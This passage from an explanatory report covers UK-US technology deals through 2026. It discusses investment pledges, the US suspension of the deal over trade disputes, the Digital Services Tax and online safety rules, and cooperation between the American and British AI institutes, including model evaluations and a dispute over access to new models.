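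Nscale is going ahead with a smaller project. With Nvidia and the telecoms company BT, it plans to provide up to 14 megawatts of AI computing at three existing BT sites, according to The Next Web. That is less than a third of what Nscale planned for the first stage at Loughton.

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI computing power, planned its Scottish data centre with a local firm, DataVita. Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026) reports a Guardian finding that a large development in rural Scotland had misrepresented its plans for a power supply as large as a nuclear reactor's output. The development is probably the DataVita site. The finding casts doubt on the development's size and timing, but does not show that CoreWeave has withdrawn its money.

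Other pledges are hard to check. Salesforce promised to spend on its British business in general, much of Google's £5 billion is for research and engineering, and half of Microsoft's pledge is for running costs. To check these, an outsider would need company accounts that separate the pledged spending from what the firm would have spent anyway. Nvidia's promise to invest in British start-ups has no figure. The AI Pathfinder and BlackRock pledges should be easier to follow because they are for data centres, which need land, planning permission and power.

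The Next Web reports that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) admitted it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". The Guardian also found that a government press release had described a £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale that nobody had signed.

### The dispute over who benefits

Ministers and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, defend the investments for the jobs and computing power they would bring. According to the release, the investments will create "tens of thousands" of jobs, and Google's spending alone will create 8,250 a year at British businesses. These are projections, and the Growth Zone's 5,000 jobs depend on data centres that developers may not build.

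The case for more computing power is stronger. According to evidence given to the UK Parliament, Britain had about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, well behind the United States and China, and many British firms rely on overseas cloud services. But according to National Technology News, ministers have acknowledged that Britain is unlikely to become a leading location for the very large data centres used to train the most advanced models.

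Critics, including the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, fear that the investments will make Britain dependent on American suppliers, and that this will make it harder for the government to regulate those companies. The companies' statements give the second worry some support. Microsoft said it could invest on this scale in large part because the government was reforming planning, expanding the electricity supply and making regulation more stable and open. OpenAI later named regulation as a condition for restarting Stargate UK. Neither company threatened to leave over a particular law, but a minister drafting one would know that investment could depend on it.

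Supporters reply that data centres in Britain give the country more control. OpenAI said Stargate UK would strengthen the country's "sovereign" computing because its models would run in Britain. This would make it easier to comply with rules on where sensitive data may go, but would not change who owns the models or decides the terms of access.

Another reply is that British firms share in the work. Nscale is British, and Nvidia's latest chips include designs by Arm, which is based in Cambridge. Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, said the projects showed that Britain could be "makers, not takers" of AI. But Nscale depends on American customers. Dina reports that Microsoft and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, account for about 85% of its contracts.

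The best answer to the critics is that British firms already depend on foreign cloud services, and would even if nobody built anything in Britain. The investments could still deepen that dependence.

Data centres also face opposition over their use of land and power. The Next Web reported in July 2026 that Scotland's governing party wanted a moratorium on new data centres. It also reported that more than 100 British projects were considering gas generation while they waited for grid connections, which would make it harder for the government to meet its 2030 clean electricity target.

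## The suspension of the British agreement and what the governments did afterwards

The United States stopped work on the British deal in the second week of December 2025, less than three months after Trump and Starmer signed it. British officials confirmed the halt to the Financial Times on 15 December, according to Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025). Kratsios, whose office had spoken for the deal in September, announced the suspension the next day in a post on X.

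Peter Kyle was in Washington for trade talks the week of the halt. He and his American counterparts celebrated a recent deal on pharmaceuticals and agreed to continue negotiating in 2026, a British spokesperson said in Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*. The pharmaceuticals deal came shortly before Washington decided that Britain had not done enough on other trade questions.

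### What Kratsios said and what unnamed officials said

Kratsios invoked Section III of the MOU, which ties it to the Economic Prosperity Deal (EPD). China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes him as hoping to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the trade deal. He did not name any British tax, product or regulation in the passages the press quoted.

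Kratsios's version of the condition was tougher on Britain than the signed text. The MOU refers to progress in formalising and implementing the EPD, which is work for both governments, but Kratsios made the condition depend only on what Britain had done.

The specific complaints came from officials whom the newspapers did not name, or from later accounts:

- **Food and industrial goods.** The Financial Times reported that American officials were frustrated by Britain's unwillingness to deal with non-tariff barriers, including its rules on both.
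- **Digital regulation.** China Daily, citing the Financial Times and Reuters, adds Britain's approach to regulating technology.
- **The Digital Services Tax and online safety.** Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, names both among the disputes that undid the deal, along with limits on American farm products.

The evidence is strongest for food and industrial standards, which several reports from that week mention. "Digital regulation" could mean the tax, the online safety rules or something else, and Kirkwood wrote ten months later.

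Officials also suggested that Washington was using the technology deal as leverage in the trade talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). This is plausible, since none of the reported complaints concerned AI research, quantum computing or nuclear power.

The British government did not publicly dispute the American reading of Section III. A spokesman for Starmer declined to discuss "live negotiations" in detail and called it "natural and normal" for countries to put their own interests first. On 17 December the government said it wanted to resume work as quickly as possible. The Washington Examiner, citing the BBC, reported that the company investments were believed to be unaffected.

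### Why the pause needed no formal notice

The United States did not have to give written notice to suspend the deal, because the notice clause applies only to ending it. Under Section III, the United States could suspend work by saying that trade progress had fallen short, and it could restart work just as informally.

The public statements leave it unclear whether the MOU had ever become operative. Kratsios wrote of "continuing our productive collaboration", and both governments spoke of resuming work, so officials had presumably begun some of it. But Kratsios's condition for resuming was nearly the same as the MOU's condition for starting. If Britain had not made enough progress by December, it is hard to see how the MOU could have become operative in September.

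Most likely, officials started preparing joint projects after the signing without either government formally deciding that the condition had been met. Whether the MOU became operative matters mainly for the timetable, because if it never did, neither government has missed a deadline.

### The talks in 2026

Talks on the technology deal had restarted by February 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Kirkwood cites, but efforts to agree on the Digital Services Tax and online safety rules remained stalled. MPs were meanwhile examining the deal. The Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from Amentum relating to the UK-US Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026) followed an evidence session on 10 February.

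The American condition concerned trade, so trade officials and diplomats were better placed than science advisers to satisfy it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, held the most relevant American posts. On the British side, Christian Turner had become ambassador after Mandelson's dismissal, and Varun Chandra had experience from negotiating the EPD. Their posts and experience make them likely participants, but this is weaker evidence than the meeting notice placing Kyle and Kratsios in the 2025 talks.

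Kyle continued to describe the deal as a success. *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026) reports that at a conference in Brussels on 5 June, he proposed a similar deal with the European Union and said of the American one, "We did [it] in three months". That would mean serious talks began in about June 2025, shortly after Mandelson's lecture at the Atlantic Council. His remark also fits his known part in the talks, although "we" could mean the whole government.

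Kyle also credited the deal with £300 billion of commercial activity across the Atlantic. This is almost ten times the £31 billion that companies pledged in September 2025, so he was probably counting trade and investment in both directions, much of which would have happened anyway.

Meanwhile, Trump escalated the dispute over the tax. In April he threatened to "impose a big tariff on the UK" (Lacey, *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious*, 2026). In late June he threatened a 100% tariff on countries with digital services taxes and singled out European nations (South China Morning Post, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax*, 2026).

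Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer. Kirkwood writes that before taking office, Burnham had suggested he would enforce regulation more strongly and drop Starmer's "tech boosterism". British diplomats evidently expected this to worry the Trump administration. Days before the handover, they told its officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

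The tariff threat returned in August. Greer told The Times that Trump insisted on ending the tax and was not bluffing about the 100% tariff, according to InoSMI's Russian translation, *Британия не на шутку разозлила Трампа* (2026). A day after the translation appeared, Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026) reported a British concession. Avoiding such a tariff is a much stronger reason to reconsider the tax than reviving a memorandum that commits no money.

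Burnham and Trump met for the first time on 22 September, at the United Nations in New York. Burnham used the trip to announce a separate defence agreement on AI. *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) explains that the agreement links a £100 million British military taskforce with the Pentagon's AI office, to speed up the use of AI and autonomous systems that work together. The two governments could therefore still make new agreements on AI while the wider technology deal was in difficulty.

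In late October, Kirkwood described the technology deal as tentatively back under negotiation, only partly revived and with an uncertain future. That appears to have remained the position at the start of December 2026. The governments are talking but have not resolved the disputes over the tax and online safety, and the American condition still stands.

### Whether Britain is giving up the power to regulate

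Critics of the renewed talks, including Kirkwood, fear that Britain will trade away its power to regulate and tax technology companies. Kirkwood points to the government's record. Starmer's ministers almost cut the Digital Services Tax in return for lower American tariffs, and Burnham's have said they are willing to discuss it.

The tax takes 2% of what search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to firms with more than £500 million in such revenue worldwide and more than £25 million from British users. The British government introduced it because companies were paying tax on their profits outside the places where they created value. The US government argues that the tax discriminates against American companies. The thresholds apply regardless of nationality, but the firms that meet them are often American, such as Google and Amazon.

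The government says it would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one exists, according to a Politico report that Kirkwood cites. British governments have called the tax temporary since they introduced it, so this is a smaller concession than it sounds. But the plan depends on other countries agreeing on how to tax large multinationals. Lacey, who writes for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, says Trump and his allies are trying to weaken an international deal on that subject. If they succeed, Britain may have to choose between keeping the tax indefinitely and giving it up without a comparable replacement.

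In a letter of 21 September to Burnham and the chancellor, published as Tax Justice UK's *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026), civil society groups asked them to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies. The groups argued that multinational technology firms often pay tax at lower rates than businesses with physical shops.

Online safety may be harder to settle. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to act against illegal content and protect children from harmful material. Kirkwood thinks these rules could be even more contentious in Washington than the tax. A concession on them would be harder for the public to see, because a regulator can enforce rules less strictly without any change in the law, whereas abolishing a tax requires legislation.

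The technology deal does not require Britain to change either policy, but the critics are right that its trade condition gives Washington another means of pressure. The size of the 2026 tariff threats suggests that Britain would face much the same demands even without the deal.

### The American and British AI institutes

All three deals provide for cooperation between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and a partner institute abroad, which in Britain is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The two had been working together for more than a year before the British deal. AISI announced their first agreement in April 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes.

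| Agreement | CAISI's partner | Planned cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| UK–US institutes, April 2024 | UK institute | Joint tests of advanced models; sharing of research and access to models; staff transfers |
| British deal, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Measurement and standards; understanding of the most advanced models; staff exchanges |
| Japanese deal, October 2025 | Japan AI Safety Institute | Measurement and standards |
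| Korean deal, October 2025 | Korea's AI Safety Institute | Common global standards |

The entries for the 2025 deals follow American summaries. The White House said the British deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The new focus seems to be standards, because the White House summary leaves out joint tests and shared access to models, the two most practical parts of the 2024 agreement.

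The descriptions of the Japanese and Korean clauses, which come from the government technology news site MeriTalk, are narrower than the British one and do not mention staff exchanges or the study of the most advanced models. MeriTalk also connects CAISI's Korean partnership with a children's education programme led by Melania Trump. That would be an odd task for a standards body, so the White House probably listed the programme separately.

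The 2024 agreement took effect immediately, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. The institutes published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models before release.

The two institutes have also worked together since the December 2025 pause:

- In March 2026 they contributed to a research paper on the security of AI agents, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. Its authors include three people from CAISI and two from AISI, alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. CAISI described the paper as a partnership in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.
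- In May, Microsoft announced separate agreements with each institute on testing its models, in Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.
- In July they published a joint evaluation of a Chinese model, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at cyberattacks.

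The July evaluation is the best evidence that cooperation survived. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and the institutes published their results a week later, so they must have been able to organise joint work at short notice. The March paper is weaker evidence because much of the work may predate the pause. Microsoft's agreements show only that both institutes were working with the same company.

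Public evidence does not show whether the pause delayed other work, such as staff exchanges. AISI's list of posts includes no other two-way evaluation with the American institute between December 2024 and July 2026, but most of that gap came before the pause. The institutes could also rely on the 2024 agreement, which predates the EPD, and the 2025 MOU does not change existing agreements.

### The dispute over access to new models

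The British institute's work faced a more direct threat in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

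The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not from CAISI or Kratsios's office. A senior American official said the purpose was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that the request was also made "because they're American companies". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) links the request to wider White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of new models.

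Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. In April, by contrast, AISI was the only non-American body given access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos, to judge its safety, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The official told Politico that American policy had always been to review new models first. That may be true, since AISI's early access in April does not show that it tested the model before the Americans did.

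On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, so the evidence for the reversal is the Telegraph's report.

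These events appear to be separate from the trade dispute. Officials gave security reasons, and the reported reversal came while the talks on tax and online safety were still stalled. But the events show that the institute clause does little to protect Britain. AISI tests models before release because companies let it, and the American government was able to interrupt that access with a request.

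Britain has been building partnerships with other countries. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany in June. These partners can share methods and research, but the most advanced models belong mainly to American companies.

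### What followed in Japan and South Korea

South Korea and the United States launched a working group in February 2026 to turn the Korean memorandum into projects. This is the clearest follow-up to the Asian deals.

The AI institutes also meet in a larger group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 under another name, with the American, British, Japanese and Korean institutes among its founding members. AISI reported in July 2026 that the network had met in Seoul to continue work on good practice in testing AI. This work closely matches the measurement and standards clauses in the Asian deals, but the network is older than the deals and would probably have met without them.

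Other projects overlap with the deals in the same way. Microsoft says that MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, is working with institutions in Japan, Korea, India and Singapore on safety tests for more languages. Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety, according to CEPA. Neither project is evidence that governments are carrying out the memoranda.

The United States has also continued to have trade disputes with Japan and South Korea. In November 2026 it proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including both countries, over what it considers excess industrial capacity (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). It could respond to these disputes by slowing the work under either deal, but neither deal is known to contain an equivalent of Section III.
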